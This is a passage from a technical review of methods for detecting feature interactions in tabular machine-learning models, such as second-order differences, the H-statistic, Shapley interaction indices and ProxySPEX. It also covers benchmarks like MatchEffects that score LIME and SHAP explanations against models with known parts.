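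They nevertheless defend tests with known answers. Explanation tools are most useful where nothing else can check them, so nobody can measure how reliable they are there. The best available substitute is a proxy test, which has the same form as the real question but an answer the tester can verify. If a tool does well on the proxy, it deserves somewhat more trust in the cases nobody can check, and if it fails, that is a bad sign for harder cases. The main caveat, in their view, is that the proxy is useful only to the extent that it overlaps with the real use.

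For anonymized tables, a failure is more informative than a success. If a method misses a planted dependence in x7 that the model demonstrably uses, there is no reason to trust it on the original labels, but if it finds the dependence, the way the signal was planted may have helped, as in the watermark experiment. An analyst could also make Karvonen and colleagues' comparison with a table, since editing a column and rerunning the model is as easy as editing a prompt. But Karvonen and colleagues could read an edited prompt and see that it was still a sensible question, whereas an analyst who edits x7 can't tell whether the new row makes sense.

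## How interactions between unnamed features are measured

Exclusive-or and OR made opposite tests fail, so it helps to know which columns interact in a model before choosing a test. The basic method is to change two columns, separately and then together, and compare the outputs. Agricultural researchers worked this way long before machine learning. According to *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021), John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert were testing combinations of treatments at the Rothamsted research station in 1843, and in the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that such designs were the only way to learn about interactions.

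### The formal definition

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, give the usual definition. Take a function f and a set I of two or more features. The features in I interact if f differs from every sum of the form

Σ fᵢ(x₋ᵢ), with one term for each feature i in I

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the columns except xᵢ. Each term must ignore one of the features in I but may use every other column.

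In the function f = x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), for example, x₁ and x₂ interact as a pair, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ interact as a trio. Every pair within the trio also interacts. If x₂ and x₃ did not interact, f would equal a function without x₂ plus a function without x₃, so the trio would not interact either.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, describe two features as interacting if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. An analyst can check this directly.

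### The second-order difference

The check needs the row to be explained and a reference row. "With" a feature means that its column has the value from the explained row, and "without" means that it has the reference value. For features i and j, the second-order difference (the calculation that gave 4 for the large purchase from a new device) is

Δᵢⱼ = f(with both) − f(with i only) − f(with j only) + f(with neither)

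Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, picture the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. If a single plane passes through all four points, the effects of the two features add up and Δ is zero. Otherwise, Δ measures how far the points are from lying on a plane.

The table uses the model f = 2·V1 + 4·V2·V3, the row (1, 1, 1) and a reference row of zeros. It shows the difference for each pair of columns while the third column stays at zero.

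| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 and V3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| V1 and V2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V1 and V3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives all three features a score of 2 because it splits the joint effect of V2 and V3, which is 4, equally between them, as it did for the amount and the device in the purchase example. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that Shapley values always divide a joint effect evenly among the features involved. Only the second-order difference shows that V1 acts alone while V2 and V3 interact, and it can be computed without the column names.

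A nonzero Δ proves that the two columns interact in the model, for the given columns and output scale. A Δ of zero is weaker evidence that they don't interact, because Δ can depend on the context, meaning the values of all the other columns. In the model V1·V2·V3, Δ for V2 and V3 is 1 when V1 is 1 and zero when V1 is 0. The credit-card data have 30 columns, so even if each of the other 28 can take only its explained value or its reference value, each pair has 2²⁸ (about 268 million) contexts.

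ArchDetect, the detector in *How does this interaction affect me?*, uses two of these contexts. In one, all the other columns keep their values from the explained row, and in the other, they all take their reference values. ArchDetect divides each difference by the distances between the explained and reference values, squares the result, and averages over the two contexts. Because many pairs share the same altered rows, 932 model runs cover all 435 pairs for one card payment.

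This shortcut would miss the interaction of V1 and V2 in the model V1·V2·V3·(1 − V4) at a row of ones, because V1 and V2 interact only when V3 has its explained value and V4 its reference value. Tsang and colleagues assume such mixtures are rare, since a reference value should represent the absence of a signal, like a blank in place of a word. This assumption is harder to defend for anonymized tables, where the model may have learned something specific about the reference value.

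### Friedman's H-statistic

The second-order difference describes one row. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic summarizes an interaction over a whole dataset, using partial dependence. To find the partial dependence on x7 at the value 3, the analyst sets x7 to 3 in every row, runs the model and averages the outputs. Write Fⱼ for this curve for one feature and Fⱼₖ for the corresponding surface for two, each shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

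H²ⱼₖ = Σ [Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − Fⱼ(xⱼ) − Fₖ(xₖ)]² / Σ Fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)²

where both sums run over the rows of the data. H² is the share of the variation in the joint surface that the two separate curves leave unexplained.

Suppose the columns in 2·V1 + 4·V2·V3 are independent coin tosses with values 0 and 1. The joint surface for V2 and V3 is then 3 when both are 1 and −1 otherwise, so its mean square is 3. Subtracting the two separate curves leaves 1 or −1 everywhere, with a mean square of 1, so H² is 1/3. H² would still be 1/3 if the coefficient were 0.04 instead of 4. Friedman and Popescu note that the statistic tests whether an interaction is present and may not reflect how much it matters. To measure importance, they suggest dividing by the variation of the model's whole output instead, which here gives 0.25 for the coefficient of 4 and 0.0001 for the coefficient of 0.04.

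They also warn that a very accurate model can contain strong interactions that are absent from the data-generating process. If the outcome depends on the square of x7 and x12 is nearly a copy of x7, a model can predict equally well with the product of x7 and x12. The H-statistic then correctly measures an interaction in the model that does not exist in the process. When the columns have names, an analyst may notice that x7 and x12 are, for example, two measurements of the same thing. Without names, only the correlation between x7 and x12 can alert the analyst to the problem.

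Even without correlated columns, chance patterns in the training data produce values of H above zero, so Friedman and Popescu estimate how large H would be if there were no interactions:

1. Fit a model without interactions to the real data.
2. Create artificial labels by adding that model's errors, in shuffled order, to its predictions.
3. Train a full model on the artificial labels and compute H.
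4. Repeat, and compare the results with the H of the original model.

One test of the procedure used 5,000 synthetic rows with 100 columns, only eight of which affected the outcome. With ten repetitions, the procedure correctly identified a three-way interaction among x1, x2 and x3, a two-way interaction between x4 and x5, and separate effects for x6, x7 and x8.

### Shapley interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index stays with a single row but averages the second-order difference over all contexts. If T is the set of other features that are already known and p is the number of features, then

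Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 2)! / (p − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

where the sum runs over every set T that contains neither i nor j. The weights come from the same idea as SHAP's. Glue i and j together, put the columns in random order, reveal everything that comes before the glued pair, and compute Δ at that point. The index is the average over all orders. As with SHAP, the result depends on the choice of background data.

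In the example, Δ for V2 and V3 is 4 in every context, so the index is also 4. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) divides this amount equally between the two features and calls the rest of each SHAP score the main effect. V2's score of 2 then consists of a main effect of zero and an interaction of 2, while V1's score is all main effect. The formula in *GPUTreeShap* (2020) has an extra 2 in its denominator because of this split. One program may therefore report 4 and another 2 for the same interaction.

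When three or more features interact, indices no longer differ only by a factor of two. Take the model 6·V1·V2·V3 at a row of ones, with an explanation limited to single features and pairs. The index k-SII, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced as n-Shapley values, gives each pair 3 and each single feature −1. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 2 and each single feature zero. Both sets add up to 6. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) attributes such differences to how each index distributes the effects of larger groups among smaller ones. Shapley–Taylor puts them all into the largest groups that the explanation allows, which here are the pairs. An analyst who compares strengths across indices would therefore see differences that come from the indices rather than the model.

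Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the common indices recover the model's component functions exactly if the explanation may use groups of features as large as the largest interaction in the model. But an analyst rarely knows the size of that interaction in advance, and allowing every group would mean 2ᵖ terms for p features.

### Mixed derivatives

For a smooth function, the second-order difference becomes the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ as the steps shrink. This derivative measures how the slope with respect to one feature changes as the other feature changes. In the example, it is 4 everywhere for V2 and V3 and zero for the other pairs. Friedman and Popescu define two numeric features as interacting if the average of the squared mixed derivative is above zero. Squaring prevents positive and negative values from cancelling.

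A model has no derivative with respect to a column of coded categories, so an analyst has to go back to differences for such columns. Second derivatives also miss interactions in the many neural networks that use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even if the columns interact strongly.

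Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, get around this by replacing ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, which requires no retraining. Their method, Integrated Hessians, builds on integrated gradients. A feature's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method a second time, to find how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i:

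Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Here x′ is the reference row, and the derivative is evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′), a point on the line between x and x′.

For V2 and V3 this gives 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. The value is the same for V3 and V2, so the interaction accounts for 2 of the 4 points. The method assigns the other 2 points to main effects, one to V2 and one to V3, although neither column affects the output when the other is zero. Integrated Hessians finds the right pair here, but its interaction strengths aren't comparable with second-order differences.

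Janizek and colleagues use a network that computes an exclusive-or to show why the integration is useful. The network's output is flat around all four possible inputs, so the mixed derivative at any of them is zero. Integrated gradients alone gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical scores. The integration path passes through the region between the inputs, where the output changes, and the resulting interaction at (1, 1) is negative. The method also works on tables with many columns. For a network with 500 columns, they estimated that even an approximate Shapley interaction index would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 rows, so they did not finish that run.

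### Reading interactions from network weights

The measures so far run or differentiate the model. Neural Interaction Detection, the method of Tsang, Cheng and Liu, only reads the weights of a trained network. In a standard feedforward network, two columns can interact only if both feed into a common hidden unit. The method scores a pair as

strength(i, j) = Σₛ zₛ · min(|wₛᵢ|, |wₛⱼ|)

where the sum runs over the units s in the first hidden layer, wₛᵢ is the weight from column i to unit s, and zₛ is an upper bound on that unit's influence on the output. The bound comes from multiplying the absolute weights along all the later paths and adding up the results. Taking the smaller of the two weights ensures that a unit contributes nothing if it ignores either column.

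Tsang, Cheng and Liu tested the method on data generated by ten invented functions, each with ten input columns. Its average AUC for ranking interacting pairs above non-interacting ones was 0.92, compared with 0.76 for Friedman and Popescu's statistic and 0.87 for Additive Groves, a slower method that compares tree models with and without a given interaction.

Two features can share a hidden unit without interacting. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) simplifies to x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but the method gives the pair a strength of 2. Tsang, Cheng and Liu reduce such errors by penalizing large weights in training. In one version, they also add small side networks that each read a single column, to reduce how much the main network models main effects. The side networks raised the AUC from 0.85 to nearly 1 on one function, but lowered it from 0.98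 to 0.70 on another because they had approximated a true three-way interaction with three separate curves. The low score counts against the method as a way to discover the data-generating process, but the network no longer contained much of the interaction for the method to find.

### How well the detectors find known pairs

The benchmark in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, August 2026) separates detector errors from model errors. Oh wrote eight functions of eight columns. One had no interactions. The others contained a product of two columns, the same product with correlated columns, a product with a negative coefficient, two separate pairs, an exclusive-or, a product of three columns, and a product that was active only when another column exceeded 0.5. Oh first ran the detectors on the functions themselves, so any mistake came from the detector. Oh then ran them on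 a random forest, an XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones) and a neural network, all trained on 3,000 noisy rows.

If a function has k interacting pairs, precision at k is the share of true pairs among the k pairs with the highest scores. There are 28 possible pairs, so guessing would score between 4% and 11%, depending on the function. The table shows averages over the seven functions with interactions.

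| Detector | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, one row at a time | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SHAP interaction values for trees, one row at a time | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| k-SII, averaged over rows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H-statistic, whole dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The H-statistic gives one ranking for the whole dataset, so the fair comparison is with k-SII averaged over rows, which was perfect throughout. Oh doesn't explain why the H-statistic did so badly on two of the models, but the statistic's denominator is a likely cause. Several functions ignore some of their columns, but a trained model usually responds slightly to those columns. For a pair of them, H² is a tiny number divided by another tiny number, and the result can be larger than for a pair that truly interacts.

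All these scores measure agreement with the data-generating process, so k-SII's score of 0.94 on the random forest is not necessarily a 6% error rate in describing the forest. On the function without interactions, k-SII was exactly zero for every pair. On a forest trained on data from that function, the largest k-SII value was 0.04 standard deviations of the output. Any additive function gives a second-order difference of zero for every background row, so the forest must contain small interactions that the function lacks.

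The choice of background rows also affects the order of the pairs. Oh repeated the k-SII explanations of a forest ten times with fresh background samples, and the rank correlation between the orderings was only 0.77 (1 would mean identical orderings). An analyst should therefore be careful with the exact order of pairs in a single row.

### Same interaction value, opposite logic

Finding the right pair of features does not show how they work together. Oh demonstrates this with two models whose input columns are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and count as "high" above 0.5. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one column is high, and the row to be explained has both high. The AND model outputs 1 only if both are high, and its row has x₁ high and x₂ low. The first four lines of the table show the average output when the listed columns keep the row's values and the rest take background values.

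| | OR, both high | AND, x₁ high and x₂ low |
|---|---|---|
| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x₂ known | 1 | 0 |
| Neither known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Interaction value | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of x₁ alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of x₁ in context | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the other feature | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Oh's label for x₁ | redundant | gated |

x₁ makes no difference in either model, because x₂ already guarantees the output in the OR model and rules it out in the AND model. The two models have the same interaction value, the same effect of x₁ alone (with the other features at background values), and the same effect of x₁ in context (with the others at the row's values). Only the effect of the remaining features differs.

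Oh's method assigns one of six labels to each feature in a row by comparing the feature's effect alone with its effect in context. A feature is inactive if it has no relevant effect either alone or in context, and standalone if the two effects are about equal. It is reversed if the effects have opposite signs, and amplified if the effect in context is larger. If the context weakens the effect, the feature is redundant when the other features reproduce at least half of what was lost, and gated otherwise. The analyst doesn't have to know which column the feature interacts with.

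On trained models, the size and sign of the interaction values never separated redundant features from gated ones. Oh's labels were right for 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. k-SII did about as well overall when Oh applied the same rules to it, using the combined scores of all the other features, so the Shapley scores already contained the information needed to tell the two apart. The labels also depend on the threshold for a relevant effect. At the default of 0.1 standard deviations of the output, labels on trained models agreed with those on the true functions in about 95% of cases, but at 0.01 agreement fell to between 60% and 70%.

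In another example, Oh applied the method to a model of medical insurance charges. On average, the interaction added about $7,200 to the effect of smoking for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for smokers below 30. An analyst with coded column names would still see the interaction change sign when x3 (body-mass index) reaches 30, but wouldn't know that 30 is the usual threshold for obesity, which is what makes the pattern believable.

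### Tables with hundreds of columns

The 433 columns in the fraud data form 93,528 pairs and over 13 million trios. Testing each of these separately is slow, and with so many tests, some columns will appear to interact by chance. One remedy is to screen single columns first. Oh ranks each column by the average absolute size of its interaction with all the others combined, and tests pairs only among the top 12. With five true pairs hidden among 10 to 200 columns, the top 12 always included all ten columns involved. At 50 columns, this took 4 seconds per row instead of 41. The method recovered the pairs less reliably, finding 61% of them at 200 columns.

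Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, avoid listing the combinations at all. Their method explains one input as follows.

1. Hide random subsets of the features and run the model on each altered input.
2. Train a proxy, an ensemble of small decision trees, to predict the model's output from which features were visible.
3. Convert the trees into a sum of terms, one for each group of features, and keep only the largest terms.

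The conversion in step 3 uses a Fourier transform. If f(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible, the coefficient for a group T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S)

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S. For 2·V1 + 4·V2·V3, the coefficient of the group V2 and V3 is 1. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives the plain average of the second-order difference over all contexts, which is again 4. The coefficients of the other two pairs are zero.

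Butler and colleagues tested the method on language and image models with inputs of up to 512 words. It needed about a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, SPEX, which takes around 20,000 for an input with 100 features. With about 200 terms, it also reproduced the models' outputs on altered inputs 15% to 25% better than a linear explanation without interactions. The experiments used up to 8n·log₂(n) altered inputs, where n is the number of features. For a table with 433 columns, that would be up to about 30,000 model runs per explained row. The analyst would hide a table value by replacing it with one from the background data, though this brings difficulties.

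The savings come from a regularity that Butler and colleagues found in language models. When a large group of features has a large coefficient, the groups formed by removing one feature usually do too (in over 80% of cases). Decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies because they split on one feature and then split each branch on a second feature that matters there. An exclusive-or lacks this hierarchy. Its two features have a joint coefficient but no separate ones, so neither gives a tree a useful first split. In simulations, tree proxies did worse on such functions. Madelon, where no single feature is informative, suggests that a dataset can have this structure too.

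The interaction terms can also be hard to understand. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts that SPEX explanations are more faithful than explanations without interactions, but finds that researchers still struggle to interpret complex combinations of words and phrases. Combinations of coded columns give readers even less information to interpret.

Another weakness of ProxySPEX is that it reports the proxy's interactions, which may differ from the model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP. Shapley interactions are additive, so the model's interactions equal the proxy's interactions plus those of the proxy's errors. ProxySHAP computes the proxy's part exactly and estimates the rest from the model runs it already has. It also extracts interactions from deep trees much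 faster than the Fourier conversion, which takes exponentially longer as trees get deeper. On 54 datasets, many of them tabular, it had lower error than ProxySPEX.

Correcting for the proxy's errors can make the results worse, because the estimate of the correction gets noisier with more columns and larger groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. The credit-card data, with 30 columns, are at that limit. For the table with 433 columns, an analyst would usually leave the correction out unless they could run the model a very large number of times. If they leave it out, they should check how well the proxy predicts the model on fresh altered rows.

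## Scoring explanations against a model's known interactions

The detectors described so far look for interactions in a finished model. An evaluator can also start with a model whose interactions are known, explain it, and check whether the explanation matches those interactions. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests LIME, SHAP and three other methods this way. Its procedure refers to columns only by number, so it works just as well on anonymized features.

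### Models with known parts

The model is a sum of parts,

F(x) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ

where each part reads its own set of features. A part that reads one feature is a main effect, and a part that reads several is an interaction. For any row, the evaluator can compute each part separately, and these contributions are the ground truth. The parts can be formulas that a program writes at random, smooth curves fitted to data, or small neural networks whose outputs are added together.

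This ground truth describes the model, not the data-generating process. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that a low score clearly reflects an error in the explanation rather than the model only when the ground truth comes from an interpretable model.

Earlier tests of this kind often treated a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation for every row. Rawal and colleagues object that an explanation of one prediction should depend on the row. They also show that measures based on ranks and signs give an explanation the same score whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) uses a better reference for logistic regression and naive Bayes, which is each feature's term in the sum that the model computes for that row. Neither model's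 sum includes interactions between features, and Carmichael and Scheirer's contribution was to include them.

Rawal and colleagues later argued that comparison with a ground truth hides differences between models that predict equally well. This is a fair criticism of a fixed ground truth, but Carmichael and Scheirer compute a new one for each model and row. If one model uses column a and another uses its exact copy b, their ground truths differ, but AXE cannot distinguish the two.

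### MatchEffects

An attribution gives each feature its own score, while an interaction makes a single contribution for several features, so the evaluator can't compare them directly. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm is designed to make them comparable.

1. List the model's parts on one side and the explanation's scores on the other.
2. Link a part to a score whenever they share a feature.
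3. Find the connected groups, meaning the parts and scores that can be reached from one another by following links.
4. In each group, add up the parts' contributions, add up the explanation's scores, and compare the two sums.

Some explanations also score interactions. For these explanations, if a group contains exactly the same sets of features on both sides, MatchEffects compares the sets one by one instead of adding them up.

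The model 2·V1 + 4·V2·V3 from the previous section has two groups, one with V1 and one with V2 and V3. For a row of ones, with a reference row of zeros, the correct sums are 2 and 4. The table shows how four explanations score. Cosine distance compares only the proportions of the sums. It is 0 if the proportions agree, 1 if the two lists of sums are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

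| Scores for V1, V2, V3 | Group sums | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 9, −5 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 1.41 | 0.05 |

All four explanations add up to the model's output of 6. The first is SHAP's. The second doesn't show that V3 matters, and the third shows V3 lowering the output by 5, although raising V3 from 0 to 1 never lowers this model's output. Both still pass with a perfect score because MatchEffects checks only the sum over V2 and V3. The last explanation fails because it moves a point from the interaction to V1.

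There is a good reason to check a group's sum rather than the individual scores within it. As Bordt and von Luxburg note, a model with interactions can usually be written as a sum of parts in more than one way. For example, 4·V2·V3 equals 2·V2 + 2·V3 plus a joint part, 4·V2·V3 − 2·V2 − 2·V3. When V2 and V3 are both 1, the joint part is 4 in the first version and 0 in the second, but the group's sum is 4 in both. A test of the individual scores therefore needs a convention for dividing the joint effect between the features.

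Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) adopt such a convention in *XAI-Units*. In one of their hand-built networks, a category c, which is 0 or 1, determines the weight of a numeric feature x. They set x to zero first and credit it with the resulting change in output. Setting c to zero then changes nothing, because the output no longer depends on c. Suppose the weight is 2 when c is 0 and 5 when c is 1. When both features are 1, their ground truth is 5 for x and 0 for c. SHAP gives 3.5 and 1.5. MatchEffects would accept these values, but XAI-Units counts them as an error.

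On these hand-built networks, two programs that estimate Shapley values had mean squared errors of 0.128 and 0.073, while three gradient-based methods had errors of 0.000. Both programs estimate the same values, so at least part of the larger error is probably sampling noise. Much of the remaining error follows from the convention. On networks trained for the same task, the gradient-based methods lost their advantage. Their errors were 0.084 to 0.124, compared with 0.131 and 0.074 for the Shapley programs. Their perfect scores therefore seem to depend on how Lee and colleagues wired the networks.

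### Overlapping interactions

In the model V1·V2 + V2·V3, both terms contain V2, so all three features fall into one group and MatchEffects tests only the total. In the credit-card data, interactions between as few as 29 of the 435 possible pairs can join all 30 columns into one group. SHAP then passes almost automatically, because its scores always add up to the right total. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that interactions among all the features, which most deep networks have, would make the comparison "inconsequential". They limited the number of interactions in their synthetic models to keep the groups separate.

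They also propose a measure, MaIoU, of how closely the parts and scores match. For each link, it divides the number of features that the part and score share by the number that appear in at least one of them. It averages these values within each group and then across groups. In the V1, V2, V3 example, V1's link has a value of 1 and the other two have 0.5, so MaIoU is 0.75. A low value is a sign that the model has large parts that the explanation doesn't separate.

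MaIoU doesn't detect chains of small interactions. If 30 columns interact in 15 separate pairs, MaIoU is 0.5 and there are 15 sums to check. If 29 overlapping pairs connect the same columns, MaIoU is still 0.5, but there is only one sum to check. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of groups.

### Putting LIME and SHAP on the same scale

LIME and SHAP scores need converting before they can be compared with the parts. LIME first standardizes each column, so its coefficient θᵢ is the effect of one standard deviation. Carmichael and Scheirer divide it by the standard deviation σᵢ to restore the original units, then multiply by the feature's value:

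LIME contribution of feature i = xᵢ · θᵢ / σᵢ

Because standardizing also subtracts the mean μᵢ, the intercept becomes θ₀ − Σ μᵢθᵢ/σᵢ.

SHAP scores measure departures from the average prediction, while the parts' contributions include their averages. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add the averages back for each group:

corrected sum = the group's SHAP scores + the average contributions of the group's parts

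They estimate these averages from SHAP's background data. Some conversion is necessary. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise calls gradient-like tests of SHAP ill-posed, because those tests measure something different from SHAP.

These corrections favour SHAP. Its averages come from the ground truth, so a constant offset cannot lower its score. LIME's offsets are not corrected in this way. If a part is V1² and V1 is 3, the true contribution is 9. The slope there is 6, so a LIME explanation with the right slope would give V1 a contribution of 6 × 3 = 18. The compensating −9 is in the intercept, which doesn't belong to any feature.

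Partial dependence plots (PDPs), which were also tested, have a similar problem. In a model without interactions, a feature's partial dependence curve is the feature's own contribution plus a constant, the average total contribution of the other features. Carmichael and Scheirer derive no correction for this constant, although they observe that some explained curves have the right shape at the wrong height. The constant therefore probably accounts for some of the large errors they report for PDPs.

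*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that in a model without interactions, LIME's explanation for each feature depends only on that feature's own part of the model, and an unused feature gets no credit. The theorem covers LIME's default treatment of tables, which sorts numbers into bins, but Carmichael and Scheirer turned binning off. Still, it suggests that many of LIME's errors may be in the size of a contribution rather than in which feature gets the credit.

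### Results on synthetic and real data

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 synthetic models with 2 to 1,024 features and interactions between two or three features. In some models, up to 95% of the features had no effect. Besides PDP, LIME and SHAP, they tested MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to rows that a random forest treats as similar, and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations. SHAP was the most accurate of the five methods, but the error of all five grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions.

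Among the others, LIME and MAPLE swapped places between cosine and Euclidean distance. Akhavan Rahnama warns that rankings can depend on the measure, but the paper's numerical example does not show this, because all three of its measures favour the same explanation.

The averages also cover different models. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that SHAP explained 91% of the models, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. Some runs failed because the altered rows were invalid inputs, and others because they ran out of time or memory. LIME appeared to improve as the number of columns grew, because it explained only the simpler of the large models.

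For the real data, Carmichael and Scheirer fitted two models each to Boston house prices, the COMPAS data and FICO's data on home-equity credit applications. One model was a sum of smooth curves (a generalized additive model, or GAM) and the other was a sum of small neural networks, with the same randomly chosen parts in both. They also trained a network on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 5 and 8, in which each part takes two pixels as input. The table shows the average cosine distance from the ground truth.

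| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
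| Digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-zero errors on the Boston and COMPAS tables are less impressive than they look because the models contained few interactions, with a MaIoU of about 0.97 for most methods. Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem on component functions implies that interventional SHAP exactly recovers a model without interactions, even if its features are correlated.

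The result extends to MatchEffects for models with interactions. When a model is a sum of parts, its SHAP scores are the sums of the parts' scores. Each part's scores go only to the features it uses, and they add up to the part's contribution minus its average. Exact interventional SHAP scores therefore give the correct group sums regardless of the number or size of the interactions.

SHAP's errors in these experiments must then come from estimation. Carmichael and Scheirer used Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets of features, and gave it a summary of the background data. The 13 columns of the Boston data have 8,192 subsets, while the 120 pixels of the digit images have about 10³⁶, and SHAP's error was largest on the digits. SHAP's error probably grows with interactions because complicated functions are harder to estimate, not because SHAP assigns joint effects to the wrong groups. Carmichael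 and Scheirer blame assumptions such as independent features and local linearity, but neither affects the group sums of exact interventional SHAP.

An experiment with a heart-disease model also shows how much estimation matters. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares explanations with the exact feature importances of an interpretable model, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Kernel SHAP reached 0.724 with 25 explained samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.626 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten features were correct.

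Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP. On the Boston data this should be expected, because accounting for correlations can make an explanation less faithful to the model, as in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment. The synthetic models had independent columns, so correlations can't explain SHAPR's poor results there, which were probably due to estimation error.

Averages can hide large errors on single features. One column in the Boston data is based on the share of Black residents in each town, and the network used it to predict house prices. Carmichael and Scheirer divided each method's typical error for this column by the interquartile range of the true contributions. The results were 0.129 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. LIME recovered only the average contribution, and MAPLE missed the effect completely.

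They also checked whether methods whose scores add up to better predictions of the model's output are more faithful. The rank correlation between predictive accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 on the FICO GAM to 1 on the COMPAS network. These correlations are rough because each is based on only four or five methods, and swapping two neighbours among four lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. The scores (3, 1.5, 1.5) show more directly why predictive accuracy isn't enough, because they reproduce the output exactly but still give V1 too much credit.

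### From known models to unknown ones

An analyst usually wants to explain a model whose structure is unknown. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that ordinary neural networks contain more and larger interactions than their test models, so a method that fails on the test models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks. In the 2021 version, they say that the test can expose poor methods but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models. Lee and colleagues give a similar caveat about their hand-built networks.

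The argument assumes that the test models are easier to explain in every way that matters, which the results above give reason to doubt. On the FICO data, LIME's error was 0.949 for the GAM and 0.193 for the network, although both had the same parts and therefore the same possible interactions. The difference must come from something else, such as the shapes of the fitted curves. A black box with many interactions but smooth, nearly straight effects could be easier for LIME to explain than a GAM with sharp bends. Some failures may also come from converting the scores, in which case they would be weak evidence about any other model.

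MatchEffects is inconclusive for a typical black box, because all the features would fall into one group. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose a test that doesn't require the model's parts to be known. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, add the curves, and compute R², the share of the variation in the model's output on new rows that the sum reproduces. For SHAP, each curve is the average score among rows with similar values of the feature.

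This test can detect errors that MatchEffects misses. Suppose V1, V2 and V3 in 2·V1 + 4·V2·V3 are independent coin tosses with values 0 and 1, and SHAP uses the same coin tosses as background data. The curves from SHAP's scores reach an R² of 0.75. An explanation that credits V2 with the whole joint effect and V3 with nothing reaches only 0.5, although it passes MatchEffects in every row. No sum of single-feature curves can exceed 0.75, because the remaining quarter of the variation comes from the interaction between V2 and V3.

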